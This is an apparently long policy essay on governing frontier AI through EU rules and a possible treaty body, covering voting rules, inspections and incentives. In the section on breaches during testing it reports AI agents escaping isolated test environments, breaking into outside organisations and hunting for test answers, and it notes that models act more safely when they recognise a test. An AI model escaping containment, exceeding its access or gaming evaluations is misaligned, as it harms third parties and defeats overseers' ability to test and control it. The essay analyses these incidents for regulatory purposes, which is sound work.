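The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still did not know how many had happened or which had affected Europe. It had learned of some from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier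 models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

The European Commission received replies from OpenAI and Anthropic on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. It had not yet fined either company or restricted a model.

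Four months is too short to judge a new regulator, and EU competition cases often take years. At that pace, though, few people might still be using a model by the time the Commission finishes a case about it. In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society, Pour Demain and others urge EU leaders to follow the information requests by using the Act's stronger powers. They also ask for more capacity to verify what providers declare about their training compute and test results.

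The Commission has also struggled to get access. It took months to test Anthropic's Mythos after the American export order, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again, according to The New Indian Express's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. The Commission's strongest threat is to exclude a model from the European market, which has little force when another government is already keeping the model out. A treaty body would need its members to promise that their export controls would not block its evaluators.

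### How the EU approves medicines

The EU does require approval in advance for many new medicines, including all new cancer drugs. A company applies to the European Medicines Agency, and a committee of experts from the member states assesses the benefits and risks. The committee has 210 days to give its opinion, not counting the time the company takes to answer questions, so the assessment usually takes about a year. The company can ask the committee to re-examine a negative opinion. The Commission then has 67 days to make a decision that binds the whole EU. The committee only advises, partly because EU law limits the powers agencies can hold.

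The Commission nearly always follows the committee's opinion, though it can ask the committee to reconsider. In July 2024, the committee recommended against the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab, which can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain. That November, after a re-examination, the committee supported the drug for a narrower group of patients. In January 2025, the Commission asked whether newer safety information changed this opinion. The committee said it did not, and the Commission approved the drug in April.

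The procedure can also be much faster. The agency began reviewing data on the Pfizer–BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine in October 2020, while the main trial was still under way. On 21 December, the committee recommended conditional approval, which requires the company to supply more evidence, and the Commission granted it the same day. An AI body could similarly start its review while a developer was still training the model.

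The evidence in that case was unusually clear. The trial had about 44,000 participants, half of whom received a placebo. Of the 170 who later developed Covid-19, 8 had received the vaccine and 162 the placebo, which means the vaccine gave about 95% protection. The committee could see what happened to people much like those who would receive the vaccine. Most AI evaluations measure what a model can do in a test, and evaluators have to guess how often people would use that ability to cause harm. The trial with novices that Righetti suggests would come closer to medical evidence, but it would be slow and would cover only one danger.

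Unlike medicines, some AI models behave differently when they are being tested. Researchers have found that these models sometimes recognise a test and act more safely in it, so good behaviour during an evaluation may not continue after release.

### Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators approve each new type of aircraft before it can carry passengers. For large airliners, a failure that could destroy the aircraft should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Test flights can't prove this, because reaching 95% confidence would take about 3 billion hours without such a failure. So engineers calculate the rate from the reliability of the parts. If each of two independent systems fails once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

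This works because engineers understand how the parts interact and have decades of data on how often they fail. Nobody can yet divide an AI model into parts with known failure rates. An evaluator who wanted to show that a model caused a disaster less than once in a billion tasks would have to rely mostly on testing, and could never run enough tests.

The method also works only when applied to the aircraft that the company actually builds. The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. During development, Boeing changed MCAS so that it could move the tail surface about four times as far as in its first safety assessment, and key officials at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not know about the change. MCAS also relied on a single sensor, so one bad reading could trigger it. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing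 employees.

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 after a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, part of its flight-control software. The FAA estimated that, without a fix, about 15 more fatal crashes could follow over the fleet's lifetime, but it let the fleet keep flying while Boeing prepared new software. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, bringing the death toll to 346. The FAA grounded the fleet only on 13 March, after China and the EU had done so.

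Other authorities had relied largely on the FAA's work when they approved the aircraft, so their approvals added little protection against an FAA mistake. After the crashes, the European regulator did its own review and kept the aircraft grounded until January 2021, about two months longer than the FAA did.

An AI body that relied on tests by national institutes would need to repeat some of them, especially those by the institute in the developer's own country. The common evaluation framework promised in the Paris Call would make results easier to compare, but it could lead every institute to miss the same danger. The hash in the developer's application would let the body detect any change to the weights after the tests, which would address one of Boeing's failures.

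| | AI models in the EU | Medicines in the EU | Large aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Notification | Approval | Approval |
| Who assesses | The AI Office or experts it appoints | A committee of the medicines agency | Mainly the regulator in the maker's country |
| Who decides | The Commission, usually after release | The Commission | Each aviation authority |
| Time limit | None before release | 210 days for the opinion, 67 for the decision | Varies by project, usually years |
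| Main evidence | Capability tests and the provider's documents | Controlled trials | Engineering analysis and flight tests |
| Later powers | Restriction, withdrawal, recall, fines | Suspension or withdrawal | Grounding |

### Breaches during testing

The AI incidents that alarmed governments in 2026 happened during the developers' own tests. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July first escaped an isolated environment by exploiting an unknown flaw in internal software, according to KultureGeek. Help Net Security reports that they were looking for the answers to the test.

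On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had breached three organisations during evaluations. Its testing partner, Irregular, had mistakenly given the models real internet access, and they got in through weak passwords and other simple flaws. In September, Google reported that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test, partly by guessing credentials (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Virkkunen has also mentioned incidents at Meta and at independent evaluators.

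A release gate would not have prevented any of these breaches and might have made them more common. It requires more testing, including tests of whether a model can attack computers, and each test gives the model another chance to escape. Anthropic's case involved an outside evaluator, so containment rules would have to cover the body's own laboratories and contractors as well as developers.

The EU faces a legal version of this problem. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model is on the market, and some lawyers say this exempts the summer's incidents. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, also say the current rules do not cover the testing phase. Punto Informatico reports that a Commission official told reporters the Commission would not apply the rules to testing as such, but that they would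 apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market.

The Commission has a reasonable argument. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks from the models' development as well as their use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The argument looks strongest against a company that already sells such models in Europe, and weaker against a developer with nothing on the market. No court has ruled on it. Even if the Commission wins, it could act only after a model had escaped, when the damage might already be done.

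Supporters of a release gate can reply that the breaches did limited harm, while a public release gives millions of people access to a model, including some who want to attack a power grid or make a weapon. A body could also refuse to approve any model whose developer had tested it carelessly, which would give companies a reason to be careful from the start. This threat works only if the developer wants to release the model. A company that earned more by using its best model for its own research could keep the model internal and avoid the body.

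One remedy is to extend the body's authority to internal deployment. Requiring approval for each internal use would be impractical. If ten developers each tested a new version every week, the body would receive about 520 applications a year, compared with perhaps 20 for public releases. Standing rules would be easier to manage. They could require a developer to notify the body before first letting a model use the internet or work on the company's own systems, to keep records of what its agents did, and to report any escape within, say, three days. The body could then order the shutdown of any model that its developer could not contain.

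These rules would have addressed the causes of the summer's incidents more directly than a release gate. Checking that a test environment has no internet connection does not require judging the model's capabilities, and that check alone should have prevented the Anthropic breaches. The OpenAI case was harder to prevent, since the environment was meant to be isolated and the agents found a flaw nobody knew about. Developers would also have to watch their agents closely enough to notice an escape, which Virkkunen's account suggests they do not always do. The EU's anonymous channel for whistleblowers could help reveal incidents a company had missed or hidden.

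The other remedy is to require a licence for training instead of release, with rules for containment, monitoring and internal use. This would cover models that the company never intended to release. But it would involve foreign officials in the company's work much earlier, and a government might refuse that involvement even if it might accept a veto over public releases.

States could combine a simple licence for training with a full evaluation before release, and require the strongest evidence before a developer publishes the weights. If they will give an international body only one power, the power to block releases would better protect against misuse by customers and the spread of dangerous weights. Governments that want a body mainly because of what happened at Hugging Face need one with authority inside the laboratory.

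## Who votes, and what happens when nobody decides

The body's members will sometimes disagree about a particular model. The voting rules determine which side wins, and the default rule determines what happens if neither does. A small change to either can reverse the outcome without any member changing its vote.

### Seats, weights and vetoes

A treaty has to settle who sits on the deciding council, how many votes each member has, who holds a veto, what the secretariat may do alone, and what happens if the council doesn't decide. Two versions of MIRI's treaty differ greatly on these points. In the agreement by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China make up the council at first, and each has a veto. The other version appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Under its Article III, the council has 15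 members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats, and all the treaty's parties elect the other ten for two-year terms. Each member has one vote and none has a veto. If the council cannot reach consensus on a change to the compute threshold within 24 hours, a majority of those voting decides. The council can meet with ten members present, so six votes could be enough to change the threshold.

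Voting rules that encourage states to join an organisation usually make decisions harder. *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), from Forethought, a research institute that studies advanced AI, compares the main options. Under unanimity no state can be outvoted, so states join readily, but decisions are slow. Majority voting is quicker but puts off states that expect to lose. Weighted voting attracts powerful states at the expense of weaker ones. The note is rough and relies partly on answers from language models, but it cites a dataset of about 300 organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. Those that dealt with security were more likely than others to require unanimity. In a separate survey of about 1,000 delegates, organisations that decided by consensus scored worse at solving problems, and those with independent secretariats scored better.

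### An inspection right that nobody has used

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand an inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The requesting and inspected states cannot vote. The council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. When both states sit on the council, nine abstentions among the other 39 members are enough for the inspection to go ahead.

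The inspected state may get only 12 hours' notice before the team arrives. It can protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons and offer alternatives to full access, but it must make every reasonable effort to show it is complying. The council later reviews whether the request was abusive and can consider making the requesting state pay.

No state requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention between 1997, when the convention took effect, and July 2025, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The OPCW, which carries out the convention's inspections, has instead sent special missions to Syria, Ukraine, Britain and elsewhere. It still trains for challenge inspections, but 51 of the 193 member states had not told it where inspectors should enter the country, and 107 had given it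 no information on radio frequencies.

The right to request a challenge inspection may have deterred some violations, but governments have reasons not to use it. A request is a public accusation, it may expose intelligence sources, and an inspection that finds nothing can make a guilty government look innocent. In April 2018, a week after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma, the United States and its allies bombed Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead. In May 2026, OPCW inspectors supported by Syria's new authorities found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Syria had joined the convention in 2013, so other members had been able to request inspections for more than twelve years.

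An AI treaty could copy the convention's default but let the secretariat start inspections too. It could also require several random inspections a year, so that a visit would not amount to an accusation.

### Appeals into the void

Before 1995, a country that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling, because rulings took effect only by consensus. Under the World Trade Organization (WTO), a ruling now stands unless every member, including the country that won, agrees to reject it. The WTO also created an Appellate Body of seven judges, three of whom heard each appeal.

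The WTO still appointed the judges by ordinary consensus. The United States complained that they had exceeded their powers, and from 2017 it blocked every appointment. Since 11 December 2019, when only one judge was left, the WTO has not guaranteed members a binding ruling with a right of appeal, according to the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS, *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026*, 2026). Losing countries now appeal "into the void", which leaves the dispute unresolved (Lester, *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis*). The Biden administration did not lift the block (Howse, *Unappealable but not Unappealing*). In June 2026, 130 members asked to fill the posts, and the United States refused for the 98th time (Kanth, *Trade*, 2026). The EU, China and others have agreed on a substitute appeal procedure, but it does not bind the United States.

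A country that cannot veto a body's decisions may still be able to stop its work by blocking appointments or the budget. An AI treaty should let officials stay in office until their successors arrive, keep last year's budget in force if members cannot agree on a new one, and name an outsider to fill any post left empty for too long. Article III of *If Anyone Builds It* requires two thirds of the council to appoint a director-general but has no rule for a vacancy. In a council of two that acts by consensus, either government could leave the post empty indefinitely.

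### Intelsat's weighted votes

At Intelsat, the satellite organisation, votes were proportional to investment. The United States had a 61.0% share, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each, according to Britain's copy of the 1964 treaty, FCDO's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives the American share as 60.1%, but the shares in the treaty add up to 100% only if it is 61.0%.

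The United States could win an ordinary vote alone. For 14 important matters, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, a decision needed the largest member's share of the vote plus another 12.5 percentage points. Canada, Australia and Japan, the only other non-European members, had 8.5 points between them, so at least one European country had to agree. If the committee had not decided after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points for some of these matters, and the United States could then go ahead with those three countries' support and without Europe's. The treaty did not mention a veto, but the United States could block any important decision, because such decisions required 73.5% of the vote and the other members together had 39%. New members could hold at most 17% in total, which kept the American share above 50%.

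These terms were agreed in exchange for a promise to renegotiate. Under the later treaty, in force from 1973, no member could cast more than 40% of the votes. *Article IX*, the Japanese space agency JAXA's copy of the voting rules, gives two ways to pass an important decision when members could not agree unanimously. The decision needed the support of either at least four governors (the members' representatives) with two thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, however many votes they held. With 40% of the votes, the United States could block the first route alone but needed three allies to block the second.

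Intelsat covered every inhabited continent by 1969, and its members took most early decisions unanimously. But the United States had the technology to build the system alone and invited partners mainly to gain influence during the Cold War, and its allies had no realistic alternative. China, by contrast, already builds frontier models. If votes were allocated by compute, it would have little reason to join a body that the United States could control.

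Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* favors a small group led by the United States over a UN project, partly because a small group would be less vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council. The United States would hold 52% of the votes. The paper acknowledges that this group would be less legitimate than a UN project and less likely to include China.

### The Security Council's vetoes

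A permanent member of the Security Council can veto a decision only by voting against it, not by abstaining. Russia and the Soviet Union have used the veto more than 100 times and the United States more than 80. In 2017, Russia vetoed the renewal of an investigation into who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The investigation's mandate would expire unless the Council extended it, so Russia's vote was enough to end the investigation.

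The same vetoes can have the opposite effect when the default is different. After the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the Security Council arranged for its old sanctions to return 30 days after a complaint unless it voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received only four votes, and they returned in September. Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran, because restoring the sanctions required no decision, but they refused to recognise the result.

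### One vote under eight rules

Suppose a council of 15 votes on halting a training run. Nine members vote in favour, including one of the two largest holders of compute. Four vote against, including the other large holder, and two abstain. Under the weighted rule, the large holder in favour has 25% of the votes, the one against has 45%, and the other 13 members share the remaining 30% equally.

| Rule | How it applies | Result |
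|---|---|---|
| Halt by consensus | Four members object | Continues |
| Two thirds of all members | Needs 10 votes, has 9 | Continues |
| A majority that includes both large holders | One large holder is against | Continues |
| Majority of votes weighted by compute | 43% for, 52% against | Continues |
| Two thirds of votes cast | 9 of 13, or 69% | Halted |
| Majority of all members | Needs 8 votes, has 9 | Halted |
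| Halt unless three quarters of members object | Needs 12 objections, has 4 | Halted |
| Halt unless all agree to continue | Nine want a halt | Halted |

Either of the two abstaining members could change the result by voting. If one voted for the halt, there would be ten votes in favour, enough under the rule that requires two thirds of all members. If one voted against, the halt would have 9 of 14 votes cast, or 64%, and would fail under the rule that requires two thirds of votes cast. A government trying to save its company's run would therefore put great pressure on a few undecided countries.

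The wording of the motion can matter as much as the majority. If the training run needed approval from two thirds of all members to continue, it would stop, because at most six members support it. Neither side has the ten votes that two thirds requires, so the outcome depends only on what the rules say happens when a motion fails.

### Wrongful halts and missed dangers

A rule that makes it easier to halt dangerous runs also halts more safe ones. For example, suppose each of the 15 members independently votes to halt 70% of dangerous runs and 20% of safe ones.

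| Votes needed for a halt | Dangerous runs missed | Safe runs halted |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 99.5% | Almost none |
| 8, including both large holders | 52% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 28% | 0.01% |
| 8 | 5% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 35% |
| 1 | Almost none | 96% |

If a halt stands unless three quarters object, four votes are enough to keep it in place. Under majority voting, giving the two large holders vetoes raises the share of dangerous runs missed from 5% to 52%, even if both vote honestly. But the holder whose company is training the model has a strong reason to vote against a halt.

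If one training run in 20 is dangerous, letting a simple majority halt a run works better than requiring ten votes to halt it, unless halting a safe run is at least about three times as bad as allowing a dangerous one. Letting any single member halt a run works better than a simple majority only if allowing a dangerous run is more than about 365 times as bad as halting a safe one. Someone who thinks a dangerous run could kill everyone might accept that ratio, but under the single-member rule the council would halt nearly every run it considered.

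These figures overstate the council's accuracy, because its members would rely on the same secretariat's evidence and many would vote with their allies. If the 15 members voted as five equal blocs, a majority vote would miss 16% of dangerous runs and halt 6% of safe ones.

### A pause that expires

The council could make both mistakes less often if it had time to gather more evidence while the run was stopped. A secretariat could order a short pause on its own authority, and the pause would lapse unless the council confirmed it. Similarly, an American federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires within 14 days.

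MIRI's proposals put a time limit on only some emergency powers. In both versions, the director-general's urgent changes to the compute threshold can last only 30 days without a vote, but Article IV of *If Anyone Builds It* lets the agency pause a run, or a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe. The director-general could therefore still keep every large run paused after a lower threshold had expired.

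A 14-day pause would cost up to $67 million, at the earlier figure of $4.8 million a day for 100,000 idle chips. If the pause prevented a $100 billion disaster, it would be worthwhile whenever the chance of that disaster was above about one in 1,500. A company that lost two weeks to a rival might put the cost much higher.

The council's rule for confirming a pause matters as much as its rule for a permanent halt. With 15 members, nine votes would confirm a pause under a simple majority but not if confirmation needed ten. If a large holder could veto confirmation, it would only have to wait 14 days for the pause to end. But a pause that lasted until the council voted to lift it would give the secretariat most of the power. A simple majority seems reasonable for one extension of perhaps 30 days, with a stricter rule for anything longer. The secretariat should also have to publish its reasons,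 leaving out sensitive details. It should need new evidence before it pauses the same run again, because otherwise it could turn a series of short pauses into a permanent one.

### Would either government give up its veto?

The United States and China have both accepted some binding rules without a veto. Both joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and agreed that WTO dispute rulings would be adopted unless every member agreed to reject them. But the United States later disabled the WTO's appeals process. Congress's 1998 law carrying out the convention also lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, although the treaty gives the inspected state no such right.

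The United States has also protected itself through weighted votes. Major changes at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) need 85% of the votes, and the United States has about 16%, so it alone can block them. The United States is not a member of the International Seabed Authority, which licenses deep-sea mining. The American government signed revised rules in 1994 that reserved a council seat for the United States, but the Senate has never approved them. Forethought attributes the American absence to the lack of weighted voting, which is too simple given that history.

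Neither government is likely to let other countries permanently halt its companies' training runs by majority vote, given the positions both took at the UN in September. Barring a state from voting on its own companies' runs, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for inspections, would remove the veto when that state most wanted it. Both might more plausibly give up a veto over inspections and short pauses, because they could calculate the worst outcome in advance, but keep one over longer halts.

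### What two vetoes add to a bilateral deal

If the United States and China both hold vetoes, the council can order only what the two governments could have agreed on between themselves. Other members can state their views and may get better information, but they cannot stop an American or Chinese training run that its own government defends.

The body could still be useful as a neutral source of evidence, and a permanent secretariat could keep working while relations between the two governments were bad. The vetoes could also restrain developers if training runs were prohibited by default and needed approval from both governments, because either could then block a run. If runs were allowed by default and halting one needed both governments' approval, either could keep it going.

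MIRI's proposed agreement combines the two. Inspectors from both countries must approve a medium-sized run, so China could stop an American one from starting. But either government can veto the technical body's decisions, so the United States could overrule a pause once that run was under way, even if the monitors had found something unexpected. Removing the veto for the first 14 days of a pause would give the body one power that an ordinary bilateral deal lacks, though it would still depend on the American government to enforce the pause on the company.

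## Getting states to join and comply

A state can refuse to join a treaty, and most treaties let members leave, so a government that dislikes a rule can usually escape it lawfully. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that participation and compliance are therefore one problem. A treaty lasts only if each state does better by joining and obeying than by staying out. Barrett thinks participation is the harder part, because states that can deter a member from leaving can normally deter smaller breaches as well.

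In a simple example, 21 equal states consider a treaty whose members refuse to trade with outsiders. Each trading partner is worth 1 unit to a state, and obeying the treaty makes a state 4 units worse off. If *k* of the other 20 states have joined, a state that stays out loses *k* units of trade. A state that joins loses its trade with the 20 − *k* outsiders, plus 4 units from obeying. Joining is better if *k* > (20 − *k*) + 4, so each state prefers to join if more than 12 others have joined and to stay out if fewer than 12 have.

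Paying each member 2 units would lower the tipping point from 12 to 11. If the treaty took effect only after 14 states had ratified it, that would protect the first to join, since each would then have 13 other members alongside it. Real states are unequal, so the decision of one large market or one indispensable supplier can matter more than the decisions of a hundred small countries.

### What members would gain

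In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed an international agency that would collect uranium from the nuclear powers and distribute it for peaceful uses. The American programme that followed, Atoms for Peace, supplied research reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries. The prospect of such help drew states to the IAEA, but much of the help was delivered before the agency had a working inspection system. Canada gave India a reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, in return for promises of peaceful use. India used that reactor to make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. The United States also supplied Iran's first research reactor, which started up in 1967.

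Once the reactors were running, suppliers had much less left to withdraw. An AI body that supplied chips would have a similar problem, though a milder one, because chips lose most of their value within years and their owners need new ones. Computing time in a data centre abroad, or access to a hosted model, is much easier to cut off.

But states value access less if a foreign government can end it at will. After Washington barred foreigners from Anthropic's strongest models in June, leaders of the G7, a group of large democracies, discussed a scheme to let "trusted partners" use advanced American models. Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI that might disappear at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. An international body could make the offer more attractive if suppliers agreed to cut off a member only after the body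 had found a violation, but Washington would have to give up the discretion it used in June.

At the UN General Assembly in September, Macron also called for independent countries to pool money and computing power to build an advanced open-source model, according to The Brussels Times' *French President slams international inaction on Gaza*. If they succeeded, states would have an alternative to American models, and access to those models would be a weaker incentive to join an international body.

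Belfield makes access to chips the main incentive in all four institutions he proposes, and would apply it to companies as well as states. A government could refuse to let a developer accumulate a large cluster unless the developer accepted regulation. This would give companies a reason to want their own country inside the system.

Money worked well to bring developing countries into the Montreal Protocol. China and India would not join the original treaty without help, so in 1990 the parties created a Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", such as the extra cost of converting a refrigerator factory to new chemicals. The first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Richer countries have since paid in more than $4 billion. Developing countries also had ten more years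 to cut their use of ozone-depleting chemicals, and they hold half the seats on the fund's committee.

The fund could work out how much a country needed because engineers knew the price of the substitutes, but nobody can put a price on a frontier model that a country agrees not to train. For most governments, a cap would have almost no immediate cost because they have no developer near the frontier. They would mainly want help with testing and assurance that the rules would not shut them out later.

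Guterres has proposed a global fund for AI capacity with initial pledges of about $3 billion, but the Bridgetown declaration names no donors, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100 chips, $3 billion would buy about 96,000 chips, or about 500 for each of 190 countries. A cluster of 500 would take almost 16 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so a donor could provide one with little worry about frontier training. But it would reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's proposed treaty in 58 days, so this aid would still need inspectors under that treaty.

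Technical help can be a cheaper incentive for states to join. The UN already supports a network of 27 AI centres in five regions, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Vukosi Marivate, a member of the UN's scientific panel, told the summit that models perform much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles, so local testers could find faults that a laboratory in California would miss. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, went further and said that every purchase of an AI system should give the buyer the ability to switch it off. A treaty that gave every member this right would offer small states a benefit they could not easily negotiate alone.

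### What outsiders would lose

The Montreal Protocol also penalised states that stayed out. From 1990, members could not import CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. Members later stopped importing some products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. They could still trade with a non-member that showed it was meeting the same limits, so the penalty depended more on whether a state complied than on whether it had joined. South Korea, a large exporter of cars and appliances, joined in 1992 partly to protect its export markets.

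Only 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, but every UN member has since joined. Barrett gives much of the credit to the protocol's limits on trade with non-members, though their effect is hard to separate from the effects of the fund for developing countries and the cheap substitute chemicals. The threat to restrict trade was credible because members had little to lose by carrying it out, and their own chemical companies were glad to lose foreign competitors.

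When Russia announced in 1995 that it would miss the deadline for phasing out CFCs, the other parties tried to penalise it by confining its exports to a few neighbouring countries, while donors offered an inducement by paying to close its factories. Russia ended production in 2000, almost five years late. Parties to an AI treaty could rarely wait that long for a large developer to comply.

The International Civil Aviation Organization audits states but leaves punishment to national governments. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes its own assessments, and airlines from a country with a failing grade cannot add flights to the United States. After the FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines kept their existing flights while American competitors were free to expand. Mexico changed its aviation law, improved its inspections, and regained the higher grade in September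 2023. The penalty hurt companies that had influence with their own government, and the government knew what it had to fix.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has no treaty and cannot fine anyone, so it relies on banks to act on its lists. A 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper estimated that capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country is put on the "grey list" of states under increased monitoring. In 2016, the FATF gave the United States its lowest grade for transparency about who owns companies. The United States had too few bad grades overall to qualify for the list, and a listing would probably have had little effect, because every large bank needs dollars. North Korea and Iran have been on the strictest list for years and still do what the listing was meant to stop.

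Macron proposed making market access depend on accepting the Paris principles, according to dpa-AFX. This would penalise developers instead of states. France could not do it alone, because the EU's AI Act stops member states from adding restrictions on matters it covers, yet Al Bayan noted that the Paris meeting had no official EU participant. Most companies could also accept the principles easily, since the text has no deadlines or sanctions. The condition would have more effect if companies had to pass an outside evaluation, but it would then closely resemble a release licence, and the US might respond with tariffs.

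### Chips as leverage

Only a few governments would need to cooperate to deny an outsider advanced chips. TSMC, ASML and the three makers of high-bandwidth memory are based in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States, and Japan supplies other essential equipment and materials. In the example with 21 states, an outsider faced little pressure until 13 others had joined, but these five governments could exert most of the pressure by themselves by withholding chips. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would use this pressure.

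Cutting off a state's supply of AI chips works slowly. If the world's stock of AI computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales have, a state that can buy no more chips sees its share fall to 40% of its original level after one year and 16% after two. It would drop out of a race for the lead. But its existing chips would still work, and if training became three times as efficient each year, it could do nine times as much with them after two years. Denying chips is therefore better at keeping a state behind its rivals than at keeping it below a fixed level of danger.

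China already has enough chips for this to matter, including the 1.1 million or so that Epoch AI could not trace to an owner. It also makes its own, though an American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could produce no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions of faster ones. Bloomberg reported three months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model in 2026. That plan is weak evidence of actual output, and memory shortages may have held production back. China still lacks ASML's best chipmaking machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype of one, but it had not yet produced a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, and people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

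The threat has also lost force because Washington has largely carried it out. A state that already cannot buy the best chips loses little more by breaking a treaty. Lifting the controls could be a strong inducement, but after the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports. Trump had explained his reluctance in September, when he put the American lead at a year or more and said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

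China can retaliate, too. In late September 2025, the United States extended its chip controls to thousands of subsidiaries of Chinese companies. China responded in October with broad controls on rare earths, metals that American industry needs and whose supply China dominates. The United States pressed for a truce, and both sides suspended the new measures for a year, according to a *Financial Times* article published in Greek on Euro2day. A body that relied on restricting chip exports to punish China would have to be ready for the same response.

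### What happened after inspectors found violations

The IAEA's inspectors report to a board of 35 governments. If the board finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, it can withdraw the agency's help and suspend the state's membership privileges. The board has to turn to the Security Council for anything stronger.

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not admit inspectors under a full safeguards agreement until 1992. The inspectors' samples suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. When the International Atomic Energy Agency asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty, as any member may with three months' notice. The agency's board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council, which asked it to reconsider. Direct talks with the United States led to a 1994 deal in which North Korea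 froze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors.

The deal collapsed in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003. The board reported North Korea to the Security Council again in February, but the Council imposed no nuclear sanctions until October 2006, days after the country's first nuclear test. It has carried out five more since. The freeze, which relied mainly on inducements, had stopped plutonium production for eight years, whereas the sanctions came too late to prevent a bomb.

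The permanent members at first agreed on Iran. The IAEA's board reported Iran in 2006, and the Security Council ordered it to halt certain nuclear activities and passed a series of sanctions when it refused, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Together with harsher American and European measures against Iranian oil and banks, these sanctions helped bring about the 2015 nuclear deal. Iran kept to the deal's limits until after the United States left in 2018. Because Russia and China dispute the 2025 return of UN sanctions, the committee meant to oversee them has no chair or panel of experts, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026).

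The latest case went worse. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA board found Iran in non-compliance over uranium traces at undeclared sites. It reported the finding to the UN Security Council only on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Russia and China voted against. On 27 October they also opposed the agenda for a Council meeting on the subject, but the meeting went ahead because no member can veto a procedural vote. Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026) gives the count as 11 to 2. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility", according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

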